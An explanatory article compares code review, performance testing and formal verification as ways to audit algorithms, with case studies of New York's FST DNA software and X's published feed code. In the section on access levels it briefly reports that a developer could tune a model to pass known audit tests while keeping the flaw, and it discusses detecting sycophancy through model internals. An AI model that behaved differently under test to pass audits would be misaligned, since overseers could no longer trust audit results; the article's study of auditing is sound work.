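# Technical audits of algorithms: code review, performance testing and formal verification compared

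## What a technical audit inspects and what each method can claim

A technical audit of an algorithm checks its data, source code, method or trained model against a standard set beforehand. Regulators, companies, defence lawyers and outside researchers audit software that scores loan applicants, matches DNA samples, ranks posts or flags patients who may be falling ill. They mainly use three methods. In a code review, the auditor reads the source code to learn what a program does and whether it matches its description. In performance testing, the auditor runs the system on chosen or sampled inputs and measures how often it is right, overall and for different groups of people. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or model meets a specification (an exact statement of what the system must do) for every input in a stated set.

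This grouping follows *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The paper distinguishes technical audits from governance audits, which check whether an organisation followed the right policies, and from empirical audits, which measure a system's effects through its inputs and outputs, for instance with invented customer accounts. Technical and empirical audits overlap, because the paper also counts running a test dataset through a system's interface as empirical work, and performance testing often does just that. The label matters little, since an error rate supports the same claim whether the auditor measured it through a public interface or on the company's own servers, provided the model was the same.

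The distinction between technical and governance audits matters more, because a company with impeccable procedures can still ship a model that errs often, and only an examination of the system itself would show it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. Its audits would cover the whole organisation and grade the result by levels of assurance. The EU's AI Act combines the two kinds of check. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), independent "notified bodies" assess certain high-risk systems under the Act by examining documentation and risk management as well as by testing.

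The standard may be a law, an industry norm or what the developer promised. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a recent book's definition, which covers "core claims, expectations, or standards". An audit needs some standard, though, and the British regulators concluded that without commonly agreed ones it can offer advice but no assurance.

### Rules in the code and rules in the weights

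A hypothetical lender uses a small program to decide on loans. In the first version, a programmer wrote the rules by hand. The program refuses anyone with more than three missed payments in the past two years, and otherwise approves applicants whose income is at least four times the yearly repayments. An auditor who reads the code knows how the program will treat every applicant.

The second version learns from past loans. Its code takes an applicant's income *I* and existing debt *D*, both in thousands of pounds, and the number of missed payments *M*, and computes

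score = *a*·*I* − *b*·*D* − *c*·*M* − *d*·max(0, *I* − 60).

The model approves the loan if the score is zero or more. The last term is zero for incomes up to £60,000 and grows above that, so the model can treat high incomes differently. The letters *a* to *d* stand for weights, the numbers that determine most of a model's behaviour. A training procedure adjusts them until the scores fit the records of who repaid. Someone who reads this code learns the form of the rule, but not whether one missed payment outweighs £5,000 of income, because that depends on the weights, which are stored in a separate file.

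An auditor can open the file of a model with four weights and calculate the weighted sum. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can read them as rules. Mittelstadt (2016), in *Auditing for Transparency in Content Personalization Systems*, adds that training need not produce rules that people can follow, because nothing in the procedure requires it.

An auditor of a learned system can therefore examine several things besides the code, starting with the training data, though each leaves some questions unanswered. If the lender's records contain few self-employed borrowers, the model's predictions for them may well be inaccurate. Yet Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, stress that the same data can yield many models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so the data alone seldom show how a system behaves. Inspecting the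 data can still reveal problems that are serious regardless of what any particular model does. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point to researchers who found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used training sets.

Source code shows which inputs a program reads, how its parts connect and how it handles edge cases. For a learned system, it also shows the model's structure without its weights, which Cen and Alur call the "skeleton". They think this is perhaps the easiest view of a system to interpret, but two models with the same skeleton can behave very differently.

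The choice of method includes the goal developers set for the system. In the standard example, recounted by Meßmer and Degeling (2023) in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Facebook added emoji reactions in 2016 and then weighted them five times as heavily as a "like" in its ranking calculation. Critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content, and users received less problematic content after Facebook reversed it. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of such choices might have pushed the company to justify them. That is plausible, though an auditor who saw only the weight could hardly have predicted its effect on millions of feeds.

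An auditor who has a model's trained weights can run that specific model, but the weights don't record why the developers built it as they did.

The last thing to inspect is the running configuration, meaning the thresholds, switches and settings that the live system uses. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes a factor in the social network's published code that lowers the rank of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. Its default is 0.75, but the production system may override it. Our lender's cut-off could likewise be zero in the code and 0.4 on the server. The blog post *accountable algorithms* (2016) points out that outsiders also find it very hard to tell which software a computer is running in a given instance. Some companies retrain their models weekly or even daily, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum warns that earlier performance figures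 may not hold afterwards. Strictly, an audit result applies only to the version and configuration that were audited.

### Three kinds of claim

Suppose training gave the lender *a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.04, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.08.

A code review can show that a program contains a particular step. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, defines the method by the auditor's direct access to the codebase. Reading the lender's program, the auditor finds a line that replaces a blank income field with zero. A tester would have missed it if every test record had the income filled in. The auditor can't tell from the code alone how much harm the line does, because that depends on how many applicants leave the field blank. Mittelstadt adds that outsiders can barely untangle code that large teams have written over years, and that some bias emerges only when a program processes particular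 data. Published code audits are also very rare. A review that Bekavac and Mayer cite found one among 176 studies.

Performance testing supports claims of the form "the error rate on this population is about *p*". The auditor runs the program on 1,000 past loans and compares each decision with whether the borrower repaid. The program is wrong 80 times, or 8%. It errs on 40 of 800 employees (5%) and 40 of 200 self-employed people (20%), a gap that the overall rate hides and that reading the code would not have revealed. The estimate is subject to sampling error, which shrinks as the number of cases grows. Mistaking the population is a greater risk. Only past borrowers have a repayment record, so the 8% may not hold for all applicants.

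Formal verification lets an auditor claim that no input in a given set breaks a given property. The auditor needs a specification, such as that for every income from 0 to 200, debt from 0 to 100 and number of missed payments from 0 to 12, a higher income with all else unchanged never turns an approval into a refusal. Each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.05 to the score, but above £60,000 it also subtracts 0.08, so the score falls. This produces a counterexample, a specific input on which the property fails. An applicant with a debt of 50, two missed payments and an income of 60 scores 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 and gets the loan. With an income of 70, the same applicant scores 3.5 − 2 − 1 − 0.8 = −0.3 and is refused. The test on 1,000 loans could easily have missed this, because it compared decisions with repayments and never compared an applicant with an otherwise identical one who earned slightly more.

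Suppose the lender retrains the model and *d* is now 0.03. Above £60,000, each extra thousand adds 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02. The score rises with income on both sides of £60,000 and does not jump there, so it never falls as income rises. Debt and missed payments cancel out when two applicants differ only in income. The property therefore holds for every input in the set, and the auditor has shown this without running the program. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum says that the only way to know a system's exact output in all circumstances is to try every possible input, which is impossible in practice. A proof avoids this problem because it establishes one property of all the outputs without computing each one.

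The proof shows only that the program meets its specification, and a program that refused every applicant would meet it too. The proof also covers only the scoring formula, not the line of code that turns a blank income into zero. For a real network, the calculation is far too long to do by hand, so the result depends on the reliability of the software verifier that does it. Specialists call a verifier sound if it never reports a false property as true, though a sound verifier may still stop without an answer.

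Which method fits depends partly on the shape of the requirement. Cen and Alur write a requirement as a function *g* of the algorithm *f*, and count *f* as compliant when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. One of their examples allows the approval rates of two groups to differ by at most a tolerance η:

*g*(*f*) = |E[*f*(*x*) | group 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | group 2]| − η.

The letter E stands for an average over applicants *x*, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and an auditor can estimate averages from a sample. Another of their examples limits the worst loss ℓ, which might measure harm, anywhere in a set *S*:

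*g*(*f*) = max over *x* in *S* of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *x*) − η.

One bad case is enough to show that an algorithm violates this second requirement. Confirming that it complies takes a proof or a test of every case in the set, because an untested input may be the worst one.

Mittelstadt's older classification divides audits into functionality, code and impact audits. A functionality audit explains the reasons behind decisions and allows the auditor to predict results for new inputs. A code audit examines the program text, as code review does. An impact audit examines the type, severity and prevalence of the effects of a system's outputs. Formal verification belongs to the functionality audit, which for Mittelstadt includes proofs that an algorithm is mathematically correct, that the software implements it and that its configuration suits the task. Performance testing falls between functionality and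 impact audits, because it checks how a system functions, but the 20% error rate for self-employed borrowers is close to a finding about impact.

### How much access an auditor needs

Each method requires the developer to give auditors access to something different. The usual terms for these kinds of access come from software testing, and Casper and colleagues extended them for AI.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
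|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submits inputs and sees outputs | Test sets, manual search for failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Somewhat better-guided searches |
| De facto white-box | Runs any process on the model but cannot copy its weights | Nearly everything that white-box access allows |
| White-box | Inspects and runs the model itself, including weights and internal activity | Searches that use the model's own mathematics, study of its internal workings, further training |
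| Outside-the-box | Sees source code, training data, documentation and deployment details | Code review, data audits, checks on the development process |

An auditor can test the performance of the lender's model with only black-box access and records of what borrowers did. Proving the claim about income requires the model's weights, and finding the line about blank fields requires the source code. Casper and colleagues classify source code as outside-the-box access, while Cen and Alur count it as white-box, so a promise of "white-box access" may or may not include it.

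Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits are not enough, though to public knowledge most outside audits of the leading AI systems had been of this kind. The possible inputs are far too many to try, so auditors rely on hunches about which ones matter, and those hunches shape the results. Auditors also can't easily separate the effects of different parts of a system, such as a filter that screens outputs, and black-box tests give little help with fixing problems. Their example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor who worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently can, from outside, only collect conversations and look for signs of it. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can train a simple classifier to guess from it which politics the user disclosed. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not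 retain the distinction, and that failure is stronger evidence against this kind of sycophancy than any number of innocuous answers.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors cannot do without black-box access, because data, training procedures and skeletons are each compatible with many different models, whereas outputs come from the model under audit. They also see practical advantages in it. Queries expose few trade secrets and little private data, and they let auditors test situations that have not yet arisen, including before release. One standard procedure works across systems of different design and still works if the architecture changes. A model can answer thousands of queries quickly, whereas a human hiring committee would need a great deal of time and could misreport its preferences.

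The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries reveal nothing about developers' intentions and that some audits need more than queries. The papers disagree about whether to trust the outputs. Cen and Alur describe black-box results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's behaviour on the test cases and leave the flaw in place. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument here, and Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation among the unsolved problems.

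Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test to decide how much further access it requires. The auditor starts from a presumption, either that the system complies or that it does not, and drops it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Their example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and calls for "statistically significant" results without naming the presumption. If the auditor presumes compliance, an employer does best to release as little data as possible, since limited data rarely overturn a presumption, whereas a presumption of non-compliance gives the employer reason to release more. A significance test also cannot confirm the presumption it starts from, so an auditor who presumes that an unbiased tool complies could gather data for years and never reach the result the law calls for. The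 law concerns selection rates by group, and Cen and Alur doubt that measuring those takes more than queries and a realistic sample of applicants. They expect audits of privacy, or of whether a model has "unlearned" data that someone asked to have removed, to need more knowledge of the model.

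## New York's DNA-matching software: a code review in court

Code review should work best on programs whose rules people wrote by hand, such as the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which used no machine learning. Scientists at New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which runs the city's DNA laboratory, designed FST to calculate how strongly a mixed DNA sample pointed to a suspect. Between 2011 and 2017 the laboratory ran it in about 1,350 criminal investigations, some of them for police as far away as Montana and Texas. For more than five years the laboratory refused to let defence experts see the code. One finally read it in 2016 and found a function the laboratory had never disclosed, which deleted part of the evidence before the calculation.

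### The likelihood ratio

A swab from a gun often carries DNA from several people. Analysts examine it at a set of locations on the genome, 15 in FST's case, where people commonly carry different variants, called alleles. Everyone has two alleles at each location, one from each parent. In a mixture the alleles of all the contributors appear together, and tiny samples add errors: an allele may fail to show up ("drop-out"), or a stray fragment may add one that belongs to none of the contributors ("drop-in"). The analyst first decides by eye whether the suspect could have contributed. If so, the program calculates a likelihood ratio to express how much weight the finding deserves:

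LR = Pr(*E* | *H*p) / Pr(*E* | *H*d).

Here *E* is the set of alleles the laboratory observed. *H*p is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the sample, and *H*d is the defence's hypothesis that an unknown, unrelated person contributed instead. A ratio above 1 favours the prosecution, and one below 1 favours the defence.

In a simple case, a clean sample from one person shows a DNA type that the suspect has and that one person in 20 shares. The probability of this result is 1 if the DNA is his and 1/20 if it is a stranger's, so the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds that the DNA is his also depend on the other evidence in the case, so they are not necessarily 20 to 1.

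FST calculated a ratio for each location and multiplied the ratios together, assuming that the alleles at one location were independent of those at another. Fifteen ratios of 4, for example, multiply to more than a billion. The program repeated the calculation with allele frequencies for four populations (Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic), and the laboratory reported only the lowest result as a precaution. Ratios from 1 to 10 were labelled "limited" support for the prosecution's hypothesis, 10 to 100 "moderate", 100 to 1,000 "strong", and anything higher "very strong".

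### The function that dropped locations

*The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) prints the full code of the function, CheckFrequencyForRemoval. For each location, the function adds up the frequencies of the observed alleles in each of the four populations. If the sum reaches 97% in any one population, it removes the location from the calculation for all four without notifying the user. Removing a location has the same effect as setting its ratio to 1.

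Suppose a sample has only three locations, with ratios of 2, 0.1 and 8. Their product is 1.6, or "limited" support for the prosecution. If the alleles at the second location reach the 97% mark, the program discards the 0.1, the product becomes 16, and the reported support rises to "moderate". The jury would never learn that one location counted ten to one in the defendant's favour. The rule applies regardless of which side a location helps. If it had removed the third location instead, the product would have been 0.2, which favours the defence.

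There was still some reason to expect the rule to hurt defendants more. If the observed alleles make up 97% of those in a population, and a person's two alleles are independent draws, then 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94% of people, have only those alleles. Being one of them is therefore weak evidence against a suspect. A suspect among the remaining 6% has an allele that is missing from the sample, which is evidence in his favor, though weaker than it would be if alleles never dropped out. This expectation would need to be tested on real samples.

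### How the function came to light

Before anyone outside the laboratory had read the code, defence lawyers suspected that it did not match the laboratory's description. Richard Torres, of New York's Legal Aid Society, recounts that his colleague Clinton Hughes recruited student interns and wrote a program to do the calculations the laboratory had described. They ran it on the data from FST's own validation study. The two programs agreed in many cases but differed in some, and the team could not tell which was wrong. State judges would not order the laboratory to produce its code, which it called proprietary although taxpayers had paid for it.

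Valerie Caproni, a federal judge, issued the order in the case of Kevin Johnson. Police had found two guns in an apartment where he was staying, and FST gave ratios of 156 for the DNA on one and 66 million for the other. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist at a private forensics firm in Ohio, reviewed the code for the defence and found the function. A protective order barred him from saying publicly what he had seen. In October 2017 Caproni lifted it at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which then published the code.

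The function was easy to understand once the file was open, because a comment above it explains what it does. It was harder to get the file, and to know the laboratory's published method and sworn testimony well enough to see that neither included such a step. Adams also noticed another detail missing from the documents. For one type of two-person mixture, the program assumed a drop-out rate of 0.41 at one location whether the sample held 25 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA or a quarter of that, although one would expect more alleles to go missing from the smaller sample.

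### Why validation had missed it

The laboratory had tested FST on 439 mixtures it prepared from the DNA of two or three known people. It compared each mixture with its true contributors and with 1,246 people who had contributed nothing. In more than half a million comparisons with non-contributors, the ratio came out above 1 in 163, or 0.03%. Based on this work, a state commission approved the program in December 2010.

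The study could not have exposed the function, because the laboratory added it afterwards. The history came out at a long hearing in Brooklyn, which the judge summarised in *People v Burrus* (2023). FST went into service on 7 April 2011. The next day it produced a negative likelihood ratio, which is impossible because probabilities cannot be negative. A programmer making unrelated changes, some of them cosmetic, had accidentally deleted a few words from a line of code, which corrupted the drop-out rates for certain quantities of DNA. The laboratory took FST offline and restored the line. Adele Mitchell, one of the two scientists who led FST's development, also added the 97% rule to guard against further negative ratios.

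Frequencies should never add up to more than 100%, but in FST they sometimes did, partly because the program gave very rare alleles a minimum frequency and partly because drop-in put extra alleles in the sample. The rule discarded the location without correcting these causes. It may also have been unnecessary. John Buckleton, a New Zealand forensic scientist who testified for the prosecution, thought the laboratory's other corrections had already eliminated the negative ratios.

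Before using FST again that summer, the laboratory ran what it called a performance check. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019), the check compared old and new results for twelve samples, and the function removed a location in two of them. The laboratory added four samples to the check in 2013, none of which triggered the function. It also reran its 1,246 non-contributor profiles, but it did not repeat the full validation or tell the state commission about the change.

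An outside inspection in 2012 did no better, passing a program that had changed since its validation. Fourteen auditors spent four days at the laboratory, and their organisation then wrote that there had been no software upgrades since 2010. This was a governance audit, in which auditors check that protocols exist and that staff follow them but do not run the software.

### Measuring the effect

Adams's review established that FST could discard evidence, but not how often this happened or how much it mattered, since both depend on the alleles in actual samples. Matthews and colleagues, including Adams, set out to measure this with the published code. The laboratory had earlier given the software to two scientists, who failed to install it. The team got it running on a simulated Windows machine and wrote scripts to feed it samples, because it could not process them in bulk. They then ran versions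 with and without the function that could discard evidence on the laboratory's own 439 mixtures.

The function removed at least one location in 104 of them, or 23.7%. The team found this in the laboratory's own data and thought it hard to see how anyone could have considered the change too minor to report.

The effect on the results was smaller. The team made 1,245 comparisons between the mixtures and their true contributors, and the verbal label changed in 36, or 2.9%. It moved towards exclusion in 24 of these and towards inclusion in 12. For three true contributors the ratio fell from above 1 to below it, and for one it rose from below 1 to above it. The laboratory's check could have revealed little of this. If each comparison has a 2.9% chance of changing its label, a check of twelve will show no change about 70% of the time.

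To represent innocent suspects, the team compared each of 40 mixtures that had triggered the function with 700 non-contributors, for a total of 28,000 comparisons. The label changed in only 0.4% of them, mainly because most non-contributors had ratios so low that losing a location made no difference. But the label changed in about 39% of the 294 results close to the dividing line, with ratios between 0.001 and 1,000. Five results went from not implicating a non-contributor to implicating one.

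Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results towards false inclusion for people whose DNA was not in the sample. They base this on plots of all four population ratios for each comparison, and the counts in their own appendix, which use only the lowest ratio, give it less support. Among non-contributors whose label changed, 43 moved towards inclusion and 73 towards exclusion. The number whom FST wrongly implicated was the same with and without the function, although they were not all the same people. Those it did implicate received somewhat stronger labels:

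| Label for wrongly implicated non-contributors | Without the function | With the function |
|---|---|---|
| Limited support | 18 | 14 |
| Moderate support | 4 | 7 |
| Strong support | 0 | 1 |
| Very strong support | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 23 |

The rate of 23 in 28,000, or 0.08%, is more than double the 0.03% in the laboratory's validation study. Both versions produced 23, so the function cannot have caused the difference. The choice of mixtures is a more likely cause.

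Under cross-examination in Brooklyn, Matthews agreed that the function favoured neither side on the overall statistics from this dataset. It did alter borderline results in both directions, and a defendant whose result it had worsened had no way of finding out. That is a serious problem, but the evidence does not support the usual, harsher account, in which the function tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. *Amicus Brief in New Jersey v. Pickett* (2020), by the Washington non-profit Upturn, describes the hidden function this way, and journalists have repeated the claim.

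### The laboratory's defence

Eugene Lien, an assistant director of the laboratory, explained in a 2017 affidavit why it had not reported the change. He wrote that the modification "did not affect the methodology of the program" and so did not require the commission's approval. FST still computed a likelihood ratio from the same formula, with the same treatment of drop-out and drop-in. But it could now omit some locations, so a defence expert checking the arithmetic by hand from the published description would have got a different answer. Craig O'Connor, the laboratory's witness at the Brooklyn hearing, accepted that the fixes met a professional guideline's definition of a "material modification", one that may have a consequential effect on results. He thought the performance check was a sufficient response.

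O'Connor had better arguments about the size of the effect. The ratios for nearly all the non-contributors in the Matthews study remained well below 1. In real cases the analyst would also have excluded many of these people by eye, and the laboratory did not run FST on people it had excluded. During FST's first year, 43% of the ratios above 1 exceeded a million, and losing one location would seldom change the wording for those. When defence lawyers complained in 2017, the state's expert panel reviewed their complaint and found no merit in it.

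Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2020), in *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*, also studied the function and concluded that it did not always disadvantage defendants. They reprogrammed FST instead of running the original program, and used different allele frequencies. Neither group was disinterested. Buckleton, a co-author of this study, helped create STRmix, a commercial program in the same field, and the Matthews paper had two defence lawyers among its authors, including Hughes. The two groups' findings are still fairly similar.

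A likelihood ratio is hard to test because it has no known true value. The laboratory knew who had contributed to its test mixtures, so it could check whether the ratio was above 1 for contributors and below 1 for everyone else. But nobody can check whether 1.6 is more accurate than 16, because the ratio depends on the model's assumptions about drop-out, drop-in and allele frequencies as well as on the sample. In the Burrus case, for example, FST gave a ratio of 476 million. Buckleton reanalysed the sample with a similar program and his own preferred settings, and got 3.2 billion assuming two contributors and 2.2 billion assuming three.

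Matthews and colleagues could therefore measure how much the function changed the results, but they could tell whether it made them worse only where a ratio crossed 1. They also had to reconstruct the version without the function, because the laboratory has not released the code from before the change. When there are no known correct answers to compare outputs with, it matters more whether a program does what its makers say it does, which a reader of the code can check. Even this check was harder than it should have been for FST. Adams testified that he had seen no complete specification of its required behaviour and no log of changes to the code.

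Courts have not settled whether to admit FST results. New York's highest court ruled in 2020 that judges could not admit them without a hearing on whether scientists generally accept FST, and that the laboratory's own validation was not enough. An appeals court in New Jersey later rejected FST. The Brooklyn judge disagreed and in 2023 admitted it against James Burrus, who was charged with a 1980 murder. He let the jury decide how much the 97% rule mattered, though Buckleton had found that the function removed nothing in that case. The laboratory switched to STRmix for new cases in 2017, but at the time of the hearing it still used FST to compare people with older samples.

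### TrueAllele and STRmix

FST belonged to a city government, while the most prominent fight over a private company's code concerns TrueAllele, a program of about 170,000 lines from the Pittsburgh firm Cybergenetics. Cybergenetics lets either side in a case test the program but treats the source code as a trade secret. According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA software used in hundreds of criminal cases faces new scrutiny* (2021), by early 2021 courts in 14 states had admitted TrueAllele's results, and defence teams had tried and failed 20 times in recent years to get the code.

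In Corey Pickett's New Jersey case, prosecutors wanted a hearing on whether TrueAllele was reliable without first giving the defence its code, and the trial judge agreed (Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic, 2021). In February 2021 an appeals court ruled that Pickett's expert could examine the code under a protective order. Upturn had pointed out in its brief that the version of TrueAllele used in the case was newer than every validation study its developer cited, which was a strong argument after FST.

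The terms of access can make a review nearly useless. Prosecutors in the Pickett case proposed a $1 million liability for any mishandling of the material, including through negligence. The Markup reports that defence teams in that case and a federal one were at first told they could view the code only on a read-only iPad, taking notes with pen and paper. At 500 lines an hour, reading 170,000 lines once would take 340 hours, and the reader could not search for a function's name or run the code to see what it did. The lawyers objected and won an electronic copy that they could run and test.

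Buckleton doubts that such reviews are worth the trouble. He testified that his team had disclosed 14 coding errors in STRmix, that testing had revealed all of them, and that he had never seen a code review find a fault. He did not count the 97% rule as a fault, because Mitchell had put it there on purpose. New Jersey prosecutors made a related argument in a murder case against a man named Caneiro. In their brief, they denied that reading source code had exposed catastrophic errors in STRmix, and complained that most of the defence's experts had never tried it.

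Buckleton is probably right about ordinary mistakes, which tend to produce visibly strange output, as FST's negative ratio did. But testing does not always catch them in time. Upturn cites an error in STRmix that produced incorrect results in at least 60 criminal cases in Queensland, Australia, before the authorities confirmed it in 2015. Buckleton's argument is weaker for deliberate, undisclosed steps. FST's output looked normal with the function in place. Hughes's team detected a discrepancy by testing but could not explain it until someone read the code.

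Most courts have nonetheless accepted testing as enough. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the use of TrueAllele and rejected a defendant's demand for its code. The National Law Review reports that the judges cited 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and a false-positive rate of 0.005%. In another case, a Virginia judge ordered TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, to hand over the code, and the company asked for reconsideration, arguing that the code was a trade secret. In January 2025 Maryland's highest court declined to hear a challenge to TrueAllele from Tyrone Harvin, who is serving a life sentence for a murder committed when he was 14. The company's own list of favourable rulings, *TrueAllele® Admissibility*, includes one from Hawaii in July 2025.

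## X's recommendation algorithm: reading code whose decisions lie in a model

The social network X publishes much of the code that assembles its "For You" timeline, the feed people see by default when they open the app. Bekavac and Mayer audited the version released in 2025, which has about 615,000 lines of code, mostly in Scala and Java, spread over dozens of services. Anyone can download this code, but the calculations that determine what people see mostly happen in models that X has not released. New York's DNA laboratory, by contrast, released the code of FST only under a court order, but that code included the hidden step, so it could then be read.

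When the company first published the code in March 2023, X's owner, Elon Musk, wrote that any interested person would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what the platform would probably show its users. Researchers had little practice in testing such a claim by reading code. Only one of the 176 studies in the review mentioned earlier read source code, that of 59 open-source mobile news apps, and none read the code of a recommender system.

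### Walking back from the timeline

At 500 lines an hour, reading the whole release once would take 1,230 hours, or about 30 working weeks. The reader would still not find the weights, thresholds and language model instructions that drive most of the system's behaviour, because they aren't in the release. Bekavac and Mayer therefore read selectively. They used X's help pages and staff posts only to decide where to look, listing the components described there as live or recently changed. Then, starting from the code that assembles the finished timeline, they traced each decision back to the components and data behind it, a method they call a backwards walk. The walk stops either at code that fully explains the decision or at a dead end, where running code depends on something missing from the release.

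The two researchers also checked that the live pipeline could reach each component, since large programs often contain old code that nothing calls any more. The 2025 update helped narrow the search because it arrived as a single change that added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195. Anthropic's Claude models helped find definitions and trace references between files, and the researchers then verified every claim themselves against one archived version of the code.

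They sorted the components into four classes:

| Class | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula for an account's reputation score |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | The factor that lowers posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III: interface only | A call to an outside service or model | The labels that a language model attaches to posts |
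| IV: opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts |

The reputation formula is an example of what a reader can do with Class I code. X calculates a number *r* for each account from the network of who follows whom, giving more weight to followers who are well connected. The score is 130 + 5.21 × ln(*r*), rounded and kept between 0 and 100. X later deducts points from accounts that follow many people but have few followers. Before any deduction, an account with *r* at one millionth gets 58 points, and every tenfold increase adds 12. Readers can't tell from the release how much these points matter, because the 2025 timeline uses them only as an input to a ranking model that X has not published.

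### One reply on its way to a stranger's feed

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the classes by following one post through the system. The post is a reply by an author whom the viewer does not follow and who has a blue checkmark, which X sells with its Premium subscription.

When the viewer opens the timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. The reply enters through a component that merges about 35 sources of posts by people the viewer does not follow. Parameters that X sets elsewhere determine which sources run and how many posts each supplies (Class II), and several sources query outside indexes (Class III). A first set of filters removes duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old and posts the viewer has already seen. The code contains these rules in full (Class I).

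The program then attaches information to the reply. It fetches a score for how well the post fits the viewer's interests and the author's checkmark from X's user database. If a switch is on, it also fetches labels written by Grok, the large language model from Musk's company xAI. All three come from services outside the release (Class III).

The reply then goes to a ranking model called Navi, also outside the release. Navi predicts 15 probabilities, each for one kind of engagement, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The program multiplies every probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds the results. With the default settings, the reply's score is

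score = 0.75 × 0.75 × (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₁₅*p*₁₅).

The score is multiplied by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which reduces it to 0.5625 of its original value. Other things being equal, the reply needs a sum about 1.78 times as large as that of an original post from a followed account to get the same score.

After scoring, up to four filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the program combines the remaining posts with about twenty other modules, such as advertisements and suggested accounts, at hard-coded positions. One module is a video carousel, and all the code for the product behind it is missing (Class IV).

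### What the numbers would have decided

The 48-hour limit is certain, at least for the released program. It applies to every post that enters the main ranking, including "evergreen" posts, which X selects by undisclosed criteria for extra routes into people's feeds. The video carousel may follow different rules. The 0.5625 figure is less certain because it depends on two defaults that X can override on its servers.

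The release is least informative about its 30 weights, which are all set to 0.0. These values would give every post a score of zero, so X must be using others. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 4% chance of liking post B and a 4% chance of replying to it. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.08. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2023 blog post by Solomon Messing, who found documentation under which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. With that weighting, A scores 0.37 and B scores 1.12. The same code can therefore favour pleasant posts or posts people argue with, depending on the weights.

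The limits on the weights reveal a little about how posts are scored. The weight for a predicted report to moderators can range from −20,000 to 0, so a likely report can lower a post's score but not raise it. The code allows 22 of the other weights to range from −10,000 to 10,000.

Even the true weights would help only someone who also had the probabilities, which come from Navi. The release also does not define Grok's labels, such as "spam", "low quality" and "slop". An auditor can see that a filter drops posts labelled as spam, but not how Grok assigns the label or how many harmless posts receive it. The name of a label is weak evidence of its meaning. Bekavac and Mayer point to files from Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, in which a list called "safety blocklist" included the websites of the BBC, the *New York Times* and the Associated Press.

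X's 2023 release included the training code of a conventional abuse classifier, and a researcher with access to such a model could at least have studied how it separated abusive posts from others. Grok, a language model, is harder to audit because it may label the same post differently when run again. X's system stores Grok's labels once for each post, so its own decisions rest on a fixed label, but an auditor who reruns Grok may get a different one. Publishing Grok's instructions and weights would only partly solve this problem, and auditors would also need the stored labels.

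### Thirteen dead ends and 36 false ones

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends on the path that live posts take. In three, the logic is public but values or settings are missing, including the production weights and the switches that turn Grok's labels on or off. Six are calls to models, services or indexes whose workings X has withheld, including Navi and the component that produces Grok's labels. The other four are little more than names, such as the evergreen table and the definitions of Grok's labels.

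Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that without the check for reachability they would have made a different kind of mistake, reporting mechanisms that X no longer runs. X's programmers rebuilt the "For You" feed around a new pipeline in 2025 but left three pipelines from 2023 in the published files. These contain 36 references to parameters that the current release no longer defines. The references look exactly like dead ends, and some would have been newsworthy. One belongs to a filter against posts from "competitor" accounts, and another let posts by verified authors reach strangers without the usual sign of interest from someone in the viewer's network. The July 2023 version defined the parameters for all 36 references, but nothing in the 2025 feed calls the code that uses them.

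That history matters most for the paid checkmark. In March 2023 the code multiplied the scores of subscribers with a blue check by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. These multipliers are gone from the 2025 release, but the checkmark is still an input to Navi, which could raise or lower a score because of it. An older service that puts verified authors first by default also still supplies posts for push notifications. This evidence does not show whether paying still buys reach in the main feed. To find out, X or an auditor with access to Navi would need to run a performance test that scores the same posts with the checkmark switched on and off.

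In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the EU's Digital Services Act, none of which concerned ranking. One was the deceptive design of X's checkmark, which signals verification but requires only a subscription.

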